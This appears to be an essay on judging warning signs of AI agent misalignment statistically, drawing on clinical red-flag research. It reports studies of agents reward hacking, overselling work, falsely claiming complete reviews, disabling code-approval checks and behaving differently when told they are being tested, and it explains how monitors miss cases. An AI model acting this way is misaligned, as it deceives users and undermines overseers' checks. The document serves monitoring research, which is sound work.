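Psychologists had this argument in the 1950s, when clinicians in the United States gave patients long batteries of tests and searched the results for signs of brain damage, psychosis or suicide risk. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, objected that a clinician who knows how common a condition is can often be right most of the time without any test. A sign is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. Nobody could check this for most published signs because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, researchers almost never reported base rates.

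Meehl's *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956) describes a sign that appears in 85% of psychotic patients and 15% of other patients, at a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic. Out of 1,000 patients, a psychologist who relies on the sign misses 15 of the 100 psychotic ones and mislabels 135 of the other 900, for a total of 150 mistakes. A psychologist who calls nobody psychotic makes only 100. Using the sign therefore increases the number of mistakes, even though it is real evidence, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6.

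This comparison treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and Meehl acknowledged that in diagnosis they may not be. If missing a psychotic patient is more than about 1.6 times as bad as mislabelling someone else, the sign is worth using. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 176 times as bad. Someone who thinks a missed saboteur costs a million dollars and a review costs fifty would still use the sign, so the argument doesn't refute the case for reading everything. But anyone who wants to act on a sign does need to find out its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, and to say how many false alarms a miss is worth.

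Meehl (1973), in *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, complained about colleagues who cited signs that merely fit their diagnosis. Suppose a clinician must decide whether a patient is a sociopath, a neurotic delinquent or an ordinary criminal. Dropping out of high school despite a high IQ fits a sociopath, but people in all three groups tend to underachieve at school, so it doesn't help the clinician choose. Reviewers of agents can easily make the same mistake. An agent that rewords a command after a refusal might be getting around a control or fixing a typo. Meehl also warned that over several hours almost anyone will do a few things that fit almost any trait, which is also a problem with long transcripts.

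### Where the red flags for back pain came from

Back pain provides the best record of what happens when someone finally tests warning signs against benign cases. Most back pain is harmless, but cancer, a fracture or an infection occasionally causes it, and doctors use lists of red flags to decide which patients need a scan.

Verhagen, Downie and colleagues (2017), in *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines lack empirical support*, traced the cancer flags to their sources. The oldest was a 1911 report by Thomas Luke on three women with pain at night and trouble walking or getting out of bed. Two had already had breast cancer, and all three died within weeks or months. Pain at night and a history of cancer may have become red flags because of this report. A much later report on 14 patients with pelvic cancer suggested several more, including malaise and pain that comes on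 gradually. Both reports described only patients who had cancer.

By 2017, 16 clinical guidelines together endorsed 13 red flags for cancer. Verhagen and colleagues could find neither an origin nor any accuracy data for five of the 13 flags. The combined list for all serious spinal diseases was much longer, and *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection* (Yusuf, Finucane and Selfe, 2019) cites a count of 163 possible red flags. Even so, according to *An interdisciplinary clinical practice model for the management of low-back pain*, the most common recommendation in guidelines worldwide was to sort patients at the first visit, mainly to find those with red flags.

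### Counting the flags in 1,172 patients

Henschke, Maher and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology*, recruited 1,172 consecutive patients who went to primary care clinics in Sydney with acute low back pain. At the first visit, clinicians asked 25 red flag questions and recorded a diagnosis. To find out who had a serious condition, the researchers followed the patients for a year and had specialists review a random subsample. Eleven patients (0.9%) had one, and eight of these were fractures, but 80.4% of all patients had at least one red flag.

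That is about 942 patients. Even if all 11 of the seriously ill patients were among them, the positive predictive value of having any red flag would be 1.2% (11/942), compared with a base rate of 0.9% among all patients. The likelihood ratio could be at most about 1.25. Sign A, the invented sign that appears in 80% of benign transcripts and has a ratio of 1.125, is therefore similar to a real medical checklist.

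The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of flags checked, just as it grows with the length of a run. If 25 independent flags each appear in only about 6% of patients without serious illness, about 80% of those patients will have at least one flag. Anyone who pulls a transcript because it shows any sign on a long list should expect similarly frequent false alarms.

Three of the recommended flags for fracture were informative: prolonged use of corticosteroids, age over 70 and significant trauma. The clinicians' own diagnoses at the first visit were even more informative. They identified 5 of the 11 serious cases and wrongly diagnosed a serious disease in 6 other patients. That is a sensitivity of 45% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 88. The invented sign B, with a ratio of 80, is about as good as these diagnoses, although with only 11 serious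 cases the clinicians' true sensitivity could be from about 21% to 72%.

### Which flags survived

None of the patients in Sydney had cancer, so the study could not measure the sensitivity of the cancer flags. Verhagen and colleagues instead relied mostly on an American study from the 1980s, in which Deyo and Diehl found 13 cancers among 1,975 primary care patients. The night pain figures in the table come from a separate study of 638 patients whose doctors had referred them for scans, five of whom had cancer.

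| Red flag for cancer | Guidelines endorsing it (of 16) | Share of patients with cancer | Share of patients without cancer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cancer | 15 | 31% | 2% | about 15 |
| Failure to improve | 4 | 31% | 10% | about 3 |
| Age over 50 | 7 | 77% | 29% | about 2.7 |
| Unexplained weight loss | 12 | 15% | 6% | about 2.5 |
| Pain at night | 12 | 40% | 53% | about 0.75 |

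Luke's three patients probably gave doctors both the best flag in the table and the worst. Nobody could have told them apart by rereading his report, because the difference is in the patients without cancer. (With only five cancers behind it, the figure for night pain is very uncertain, but there is no sign that the flag works.)

Verhagen and colleagues judged just two cancer flags informative. They had set the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 15, enough to raise the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 10%. A history of cancer had ratios from 6.4 to 15.3, so it met the threshold only in the study with the highest ratio. "Strong clinical suspicion" had ratios from 12.0 to 54.2, but the 54.2 comes from a study with a single confirmed cancer. It also isn't much use on a checklist because the studies didn't report which cues made the doctors suspicious, as Lancaster, Goldman and colleagues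 (2020) point out in *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?*

The evidence has held up better for fractures. Storari, Piai and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*, report that a 2023 review again picked out older age, trauma and corticosteroid use, along with neurological signs. For infections, Yusuf and colleagues tried to measure how accurate the flags were but could not. They found 40 papers describing 2,224 infected patients, of whom 55% had a fever and 18% had diabetes, but almost no data on how often these appear in patients whose back pain is harmless. The most common sign was spinal pain, at 72%, which does not help identify infection among patients who all have back pain.

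### The clinicians' reply

Many clinicians still use red flags and have some good arguments for doing so. One is that nobody should use a flag alone. Medical Xpress (2009) quotes Henschke and colleagues themselves as recommending research on combinations of flags, and Storari and colleagues found the same advice in several guidelines.

Deyo and Diehl tried this by combining a history of cancer with a blood test for inflammation. Their rule classified 97% of the 1,975 patients correctly, but a doctor who told all of them that they didn't have cancer would have been right 99.3% of the time. This was the problem that worried Meehl and Rosen. The rule also missed 6 of the 13 cancers. It was still better than using a history of cancer alone, because it found seven cancers instead of four and, judging from these figures, roughly 12% of the patients it picked out had cancer, about the same as before.

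Clinicians also say that red flags are meant as prompts for judgement, not diagnoses. The Sydney results support this, since the clinicians did far better than the "any red flag" rule would have. But the clinicians had asked all 25 questions before making their diagnoses, so the study can't show how much the flags helped.

Studies with few true cases can also misjudge a sign. Henschke and colleagues tested a rule for fractures that combined four features, and its area under the curve was 0.834, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.654 to 1.014. An area under the curve can't be higher than 1, so the study's eight fractures were too few to produce a sensible interval. A flag that looks useless in a study this small might be moderately good.

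Finally, dropping a flag can do harm. *The Reliability of Red Flags in Spinal Cord Compression* cites evidence that patients with compressed nerves at the base of the spine benefit from surgery within 48 hours. Yusuf and colleagues report that damages in Britain's National Health Service averaged £433,296 for a spinal infection that doctors failed to diagnose properly. Nobody has tested the five cancer flags that lack data, so it would be a mistake to treat them as having failed. Verhagen and colleagues mention a sensible compromise from the American College of Physicians, which is to start ordinary treatment when suspicion is weak and check later that the patient is recovering. A monitoring team could similarly note an untested sign and look at the agent's next few runs before spending hours on the run where it appeared.

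### The same argument about AI

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about research on AI models. They criticise studies that describe a model in human terms, for instance as deceiving people or trying to preserve itself, before anyone has ruled out simpler explanations.

Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment much like a red flag study. They took two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity, and tested them on examples that were honest but looked deceptive. These included sarcasm, a game in which the user asks for wrong answers only, a model playing a medieval peasant who knows no better, and a model translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these examples, which suggests that they respond partly to falsehoods and dramatic settings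 rather than to an intention to deceive.

Another experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Gupta and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on odd but harmless material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and 4.5% did after training on scatological themes. Without a control like this, finding 6% misaligned answers after training a model on harmful material therefore shows very little. The misalignment rate for the same answers also ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge they used and where they set the cutoff.

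Researchers reported that models had sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Others later found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Researchers can tell such explanations apart with causal tests, which change one thing at a time, for example by making the instructions clear and seeing whether the behaviour stops. A reviewer who can rerun an agent's task could test a warning sign the same way.

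Gupta and colleagues accept that simply observing a behaviour can justify monitoring and further investigation, even if the sign is untested. They also discuss the objection that people have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They demand that nobody present uncertain evidence as settled. This seems more defensible than a rule against acting on untested signs at all, at least when reviewing time is plentiful. A team with time for only 540 reviews would put the tested signs first under either rule, so its choices would be much the same.

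### Are there enough misaligned runs to test on?

Confirmed cases of serious misalignment are scarce, and without them nobody can measure a sign's sensitivity. Doctors who study spinal infection have the same problem, because the infection affects only 0.2 to 2.4 people per 100,000 each year. Even at the higher rate, researchers would have to follow about 460,000 people for a year to see 11 cases.

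However, measuring the false positive rate doesn't require any misaligned runs, and the false positive rate is often enough to reject a sign. No sign can appear in more than 100% of misaligned runs, so

$$\text{likelihood ratio} \le \frac{1}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

A sign that appears in 80% of benign runs has a ratio of at most 1.25, even for a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen yet. In Sydney, none of the patients had cancer and 17.2% had pain that came on gradually, so the ratio for that cancer flag can't be above 5.8 in patients like these. If misalignment is rare, a developer can estimate how often a sign appears in benign runs without labeling them, because the rate across all runs is nearly the same. In the invented example, sign A appears in 80% of benign transcripts and 80.01% of all transcripts.

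A few cases can also be enough to confirm a very good sign. If a sign appears in 4 of 10 misaligned runs, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 17% to 69%. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, its likelihood ratio is between 34 and 137, and the sign is worth using at either end of that range. The shortage of cases is a bigger problem for middling signs. With a false positive rate of 10%, the same 4 out of 10 would give a ratio between 1.7 and 6.9, and a team might want to treat a sign with a ratio of 1.7 very differently from one with a ratio of 6.9.

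These calculations assume that the next misaligned run will resemble the ten in the sample. If it doesn't, the measured sensitivity could be badly wrong, and counting more benign runs won't correct it. The objection is right on this point, which is a good reason to keep reading some transcripts at random.

### How to test a sign

Epidemiologists often investigate rare diseases with case-control studies, which compare people who have the disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls). The same design suits misaligned runs, and researchers have begun to test signs in agent transcripts against benign controls.

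The first step is to define misalignment without mentioning the sign. If the sign is a remark about being tested, misalignment could be defined as changing files the agent was told not to change and then hiding it. Small differences in the definition can greatly change how many cases are counted. Rhon, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses*, studied 1.2 million people who sought care for back pain in the US military health system. Within 90 days, 1.2% had a diagnosis of infection, but the figure was 0.009% when urinary tract infections were excluded. The definition should also say how long to wait before calling a run benign, since some problems are discovered late. In the military study, the median serious diagnosis came 22 days after the first visit.

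Next, the researcher matches each misaligned run with several benign runs of about the same length on the same kind of task. Otherwise a sign could look informative just because the misaligned runs were longer or involved different work. But a false positive rate measured on these matched runs applies only to similar runs. To learn how many flags the sign would produce in practice, the researcher also has to count how often it appears in a random sample of ordinary transcripts.

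People labeling the runs should work blind. One reader decides whether the sign is present without knowing how the run turned out, and another reads a copy with the sign blacked out and decides whether the run was misaligned. Verhagen and colleagues gave lower ratings to two of the back pain studies mainly because the people who decided which patients had cancer already knew which red flags the patients had.

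Finally, the researcher reports both rates with their intervals. Suppose a sign appears in 30 of 50 misaligned runs and 40 of 200 benign ones. Its sensitivity is 60% (with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%), its false positive rate is 20% (15% to 26%), and its likelihood ratio is 3. Using the letters from the table of four counts, where a and b are the misaligned and benign runs that show the sign, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

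$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{a+c} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{b+d}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{30} - \frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{40} - \frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.18$$

This gives an interval for the ratio of about 2.1 to 4.3. (The formula ignores the matching, so it is only a rough guide.)

A case-control study can't directly give a sign's positive predictive value. Of the 70 runs that show the sign, 30 (43%) are misaligned, but that percentage depends on the researcher's choice to include one misaligned run for every four benign ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, the positive predictive value would be 0.3%.

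### Easy controls and circular labels

A careless choice of controls can make a sign look much better than it is. Spinal tenderness looked promising in hospital patients with cancer, where it appeared in 54% to 80% of those whose cancer had spread to the spine and 22% to 30% of the others. Among primary care patients with back pain, it appeared in 15% of those with cancer and 40% of those without. The results differ partly because the cancer cases were different, and probably also because people who see a doctor about back pain tend to have tender backs whatever the cause. The detector of hijacked agents also looked about three times as informative against ordinary runs as against hard negatives, so it is best to report the false positive rate for each group.

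A sign can also seem informative because reviewers used it to choose which runs to label. Suppose a remark about being tested appears in 5% of misaligned runs and 5% of ordinary runs, so it is worthless as a sign. If reviewers open only transcripts with that remark, every misaligned run they confirm will contain it, and its measured sensitivity will be 100%. Dividing that by the 5% of ordinary runs that contain the remark gives a likelihood ratio of 20, although the true ratio is 1.

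Henschke and colleagues avoided this by following all their patients for a year, with or without red flags. A monitoring team can do something similar by reviewing transcripts at random, but at a base rate of 0.1% it would have to read about 1,000 for each misaligned run it found. Most teams will therefore also need cases found in other ways, such as through user complaints or damage discovered later.

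## The case for counting common signs instead of investigating each one

When misalignment is rare, a sign that appears in most transcripts must also appear in most benign ones, so it provides almost no evidence of misalignment. But some kinds of misbehaviour are not rare. Suppose agents cheat in 60% of runs on a difficult task, and a sign appears in 80% of the runs with cheating and 5% of the others. Because cheating is common, the sign appears in half of all transcripts, yet its likelihood ratio is 16.

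Investigating every one of these transcripts would still be a poor use of time. A flag is right 96% of the time, so a reviewer with 50,000 flagged transcripts would mostly confirm what they already expected. It would be more useful to know how often agents cheat, on which tasks, and whether the newest model does it more than the last one. A reviewer can learn this from a sample, and knowing it helps the developer fix the cause. AI monitors may also be good enough for counting even when they aren't good enough for other jobs. Hall and Thompson doubted that AI auditors could catch nearly every case, but thought them better suited to estimating rates.

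### Reward hacking in most runs

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a similarly high rate of reward hacking. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by stealing an answer key, exploiting a bug or manipulating the grader. The researchers examined three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

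The definition of reward hacking is broad. The hacking took the form of models recognising that they were in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem themselves. An agent that recites a memorised solution has disobeyed an instruction, but this is far less serious than breaking into another company's systems. Counting only the runs in which an agent tampered with a grader would presumably give a much lower figure. To the extent that thinking about hidden tests counts as reward hacking, it can't also serve as independent evidence of it.

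Goodfire also wanted a cheaper way to count. AI companies produce too many transcripts for people to read (a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million), and using a second language model to judge each one is slow and expensive. Probes of the model's internal activity cost much less. The researchers found the signal by taking the difference between the model's average internal activity on different sets of simple, made-up code examples. They then checked what the signal meant by looking for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

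According to Goodfire, probes for this signal caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. They also work in real time, so a developer could pause a run while the agent is cheating. The developer could also use them to find broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and fix them before training continues. Counting suits this second use especially well. If the probe fires in most runs of one environment and few runs of another, the first environment probably needs repair, and the developer can learn this without reading thousands of transcripts.

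However, the two internet passages only describe cheating, so an agent that warns its user about an easily gamed test might set off the same signal. Gupta and colleagues found this kind of problem with deception probes, which flagged sarcasm and role-play, so it would be worth testing Goodfire's probes on honest discussions of cheating before relying on the rates they produce.

### Severe cases in ordinary coding work

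Agents may cheat more on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, studied ordinary work in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

The researchers chose two behaviours after reading sessions themselves. The first is overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted a set of tests. The second, which Transluce calls monitor evasion, is weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

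For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a rubric with a definition, a procedure and worked examples. A language model applied the rubric to each transcript and decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that was hard to judge, and whether the case was severe. To avoid false positives among the severe cases, the researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked cases the model had called severe and rewrote the rubrics. A second model then argued as strongly as it could that the agent had not misbehaved, and decided whether to overturn the first verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

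| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour is therefore right for SWE-chat, but the rate across all 8,600 sessions was about 1.1%. Both columns come from the same judge and rubrics. Unless the judge made very different mistakes on the two collections, the gap comes from differences in who used the agents and what they used them for.

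The rates may differ partly because some sessions have no review process for an agent to evade. A single SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained explicit rules about code review, accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. This also makes the 1.9% rate (about 95 cases in 4,990 sessions) less certain than a simple 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.3% suggests, because that interval treats every session as independent. Without this user, there would have been only about 50 cases.

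### How definitions and severity set the base rate

Transluce called a case severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent switched off a rule that required someone to approve its code, merged the code into the main version of the project, and switched the rule back on. Another agent skipped some automatic checks when it saved its work to a side branch. Transluce did not call this severe, because a human reviewer would still see the code before it went into the main version. A count of all monitor evasion would include both cases, because both agents weakened a check without permission.

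The effect of a definition is easiest to see when the runs stay the same. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the models' context windows, and nobody pressured the agents to lie. The researchers used the agents' tool calls to work out which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. A language model then compared this list with the agent's report to check whether the agent had admitted to leaving any files unopened.

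| What counts as misbehaviour | All 1,140 runs | Grok-4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at least one file | 67.9% | 82% | 61% |
| Missing a file and misleading the user about it | 54.6% | 62% | 36% |
| Missing a file and explicitly claiming a complete review | 35.9% | 8% | 36% |

The overall base rate is nearly twice as high under the broadest definition as under the narrowest. The choice of definition can also change which model looks better. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review much less often than Claude Opus 5, but it often didn't mention the gap, so it misled users more often overall. Both definitions are reasonable. A user who relies on the review is worse off whether the model falsely claims it was complete or doesn't mention the gap, while a developer who wants to know how often a model states falsehoods might prefer the narrower definition.

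Comparisons between studies are much harder because the definition, the severity bar and the sample all differ. Smyth and colleagues report in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. If that share applies to the 16,118 episodes that passed the second check, about 3,600 of them were inaccurate self-reporting, or 18 for every 100 sessions. This is ten times Transluce's rate of severe overselling in SWE-chat, but it doesn't show that the agents were ten times as dishonest. Smyth and colleagues included minor cases and counted episodes, which can occur several times in a session, while Transluce counted sessions with severe overselling. The users, tasks and models may also have differed.

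Transluce warns against comparing models even within its own data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. If developers give the strongest model their hardest jobs, it could have the highest overall rate of overselling even if it oversells less than any other model on the same job.

Small changes to a test can also change its result. In a quick experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The measured drop in cheating between the two versions was therefore about two fifths without the line and about seven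 eighths with it. An advantage of counting signs in real sessions, as Transluce did, is that the agents are not being tested.

### Greenblatt's argument from everyday misbehaviour

Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed argument for taking common misbehaviour seriously. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he disputes the view, which he considers widespread in AI companies, that current models try to do what they are supposed to. His evidence is mainly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

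Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The model tries to look as though it has done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He thinks the main cause is training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily check its quality. As a result, the problem is worst on large, difficult tasks without a clear test of success, and much milder in ordinary programming with an attentive user.

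He thinks this behaviour probably comes from a collection of habits that worked in training, not from coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. But he still considers it dangerous. People will soon want AI to do much of the research on AI safety, which is hard to check, and a model that makes poor research look good would do the most damage there. Stronger versions of the same tendency could lead a model to seize control of how people judge its success. And if training rewards cheating while companies select for models that don't cheat in normal use, they could end up with models that hide their aims.

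Counting can reveal a problem even when no single transcript is alarming. One case of an agent skipping part of a task and marking it complete is hardly worth investigating, but if agents do it in a third of difficult tasks, people shouldn't trust their reports. Greenblatt's evidence doesn't establish such a rate, because he was working near the limits of what the models could do and wasn't counting. Smyth and colleagues later counted, using newer models from several companies, and their figure of 54.6% supports his claim about overselling. They also found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file, so the misleading reports hid real failures.

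### Do shortcuts reveal hidden aims?

An obvious objection is that a model can repeatedly take shortcuts without having any goal beyond finishing the task. Transluce's researchers found that agents that disabled checks often reasoned that this was "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially for small changes. This looks more like corner-cutting than sabotage. Greenblatt would mostly agree about current models, but he disagrees about what the shortcuts could develop into.

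The statistics support counting common signs instead of investigating each one. Suppose someone treats reward hacking as a sign that a model has hidden long-term aims, and suppose such aims are rare. A sign that appears in 50% of benign runs has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, and one that appears in 96% has a ratio of at most 1.04. At the rates Goodfire found, seeing an agent hack its reward is therefore almost no evidence that this agent is scheming, even if every scheming agent would do it.

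But reward hacking is worth counting even if it has no link to hidden aims, because it is bad in itself. The likelihood ratio also doesn't show whether reward hacking causes other problems. Goodfire notes that rewarding a model for cheating may push it towards more general misbehaviour. If so, a high rate of reward hacking during training would be a good reason to change the training, although reward hacking would still be a poor way to choose which transcripts to investigate.

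I think people should therefore count common misbehaviour instead of investigating each instance, but they should say which behaviour they counted. "Agents claimed to have read files they had not opened in 36% of runs" is much harder to misread than "agents were misaligned in 36% of runs".

### Correcting a count for the monitor's mistakes

The share of transcripts that a monitor flags can differ from the share that are misaligned, because the monitor misses some misaligned transcripts and flags some benign ones. If the monitor's error rates are known, a standard correction can account for both kinds of error.

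Write π for the true rate of misalignment, q for the flagged rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Misaligned transcripts that the monitor catches make up Se × π of the total, and benign transcripts that it flags make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). Adding them gives

$$q = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Collecting the terms that contain π turns this into

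$$q = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\pi + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' output. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the monitor would raise if every transcript were benign. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the result to account for missed cases.

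Suppose a monitor flags 6.8% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 90%. The estimate then depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 94% | 0.95% |
| 93% | below zero |

If specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would fall by more than half. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, with specificity at 95%, the estimate would rise only from 2.1% to 2.4%. Nearly all transcripts are benign, so at 95% specificity, false alarms account for about 4.9 of the 6.8 percentage points.

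A negative rate is impossible, so researchers usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of peer review comments were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so the paper set the rate to zero whenever the model classified fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A zero obtained this way shouldn't reassure anyone, because it means only that false alarms could account for all the flags, and some of the flags may still be real cases.

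Measuring specificity precisely enough takes many labelled transcripts. If 190 of 200 benign transcripts are correctly left unflagged, the estimated specificity is 95%, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%, so the true rate could be anything from zero to nearly 5%. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point on either side would take about 7,300 benign transcripts, and the estimated true rate would still range from about 1.5% to 2.7%.

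The correction is much more reliable when misbehaviour is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. Its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%, so the false alarms and missed cases almost cancelled out, and the corrected rate was 26.5%. The researchers measured specificity on only 137 benign skills, but allowing for that uncertainty still gives a useful estimate of about 21% to 29%.

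A judge with low sensitivity can also undercount defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in agents' conversations with customers. If such a judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, correcting for its errors puts the true rate somewhere between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. If it reports none, no correction can recover the true rate. The 0.0% rate of monitor evasion in Transluce's own sessions is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the judge would have caught any severe cases.

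### Counting changes

A developer who can't pin down a rate can often still tell whether it has changed. Suppose the monitor flags 6.8% of transcripts one month and 8.5% the next, on the same kinds of task. If its error rates stay the same, the false alarm term cancels when one month's equation is subtracted from the other's:

$$q_2 - q_1 = (Se + Sp - 1)(\pi_2 - \pi_1)$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate rose by 1.7/0.85, or 2.0 percentage points. If specificity is really 94%, the estimated rise is still 2.0 points, even though the same one-point difference more than halved the estimated rate. About 1,900 transcripts a month would be enough for a change of this size to exceed its margin of error.

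This makes counting a good way to follow trends and compare models, provided that the tasks match and the monitor makes mistakes at the same rate on both sides. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of runs, but the first writes more persuasive reports, so the monitor catches only 60% of its misbehaviour, compared with 90% of the second's. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of the runs without misbehaviour, it flags 16% of the first model's runs and 22% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the second model's error rates gives an estimate of 13% for the first model, instead of the true 20%. This could happen in practice, because Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups often convinced AI reviewers too.

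Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that AI judges' error rates differed greatly between two models whose answers to biology questions they marked. One judge's sensitivity plus specificity, minus one, was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's, on a scale where a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before deciding whether to use shared rates. This requires more labelling, but a team that skips it may be measuring which model's wrong answers the judge more often marks as correct.

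Matching the tasks can also hide misbehaviour. Greenblatt points out that misbehaviour is worst near the limit of what a model can do, and this limit moves as models improve. A fixed set of tasks gets easier for each new model, so the measured rate can fall while agents behave just as badly on the harder work that people now give them. It is probably best to keep one fixed set and add a second that gets harder as models improve. The fixed set shows whether behaviour on known tasks has improved, and the second is closer to what users experience.

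### Rates too low to count

Counting fails for very rare events. At a true rate of 0.1%, the monitor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.09% of transcripts. If misalignment doubles to 0.2%, it flags 5.17%. A developer would need more than 500,000 transcripts in each period for that difference to exceed its margin of error, and a rise of 0.1 percentage points in specificity would hide the doubling.

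Even a much better monitor can leave a large error in the estimated rate of a rare behavior. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that with a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of only 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the uncorrected estimate is still 90% too high. The correction would remove this error if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly, but estimating such a small rate precisely would require labeling tens of thousands of benign transcripts.

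*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) avoided the problem when searching police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It first narrowed the reports to a group in which such cases were about a thousand times as common, then applied the correction only within that group. A developer could do the same with sabotage by having people check the transcripts that show a rare and informative sign, such as sign B. The resulting count would be a minimum because it would leave out any sabotage without the sign (for sign B, 60 of the 100 misaligned transcripts).

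## Which signs separate misaligned runs from benign ones

Signs A and B are invented, but a team deciding what to look for needs the likelihood ratios of real signs. Few papers about agents report these ratios, but several publish enough counts to calculate them. The most useful evidence is about three signs that reviewers often cite: a remark that the task might be a test, a score higher than the agent's real progress, and a confident announcement that the job is done.

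### Predicting misbehaviour and causing it

A sign predicts misbehaviour if it appears more often in misaligned runs than in benign ones. It causes misbehaviour if adding it to a run makes the agent more likely to misbehave. A sign can predict without causing, as fever helps doctors find infections but doesn't cause them. A sign that does neither is incidental. A predictive sign is enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but preventing misbehaviour requires knowing its cause.

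A sign can be nearly useless for choosing transcripts even if it causes misbehavior. Suppose agents notice that they are in a test in 90,000 of 100,000 runs, and that noticing doubles their chance of misbehaving, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Then agents notice the test in 180 of the 190 misaligned runs (95%), but also in 90% of the benign runs, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.05.

### Runs that mention a test

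Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Researchers call it verbalised when the model's reasoning mentions this. Reviewers look for it because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be dangerous in real use. The simplest way to check whether the sign separates misaligned runs from benign ones is to run one model on one task many times and compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't.

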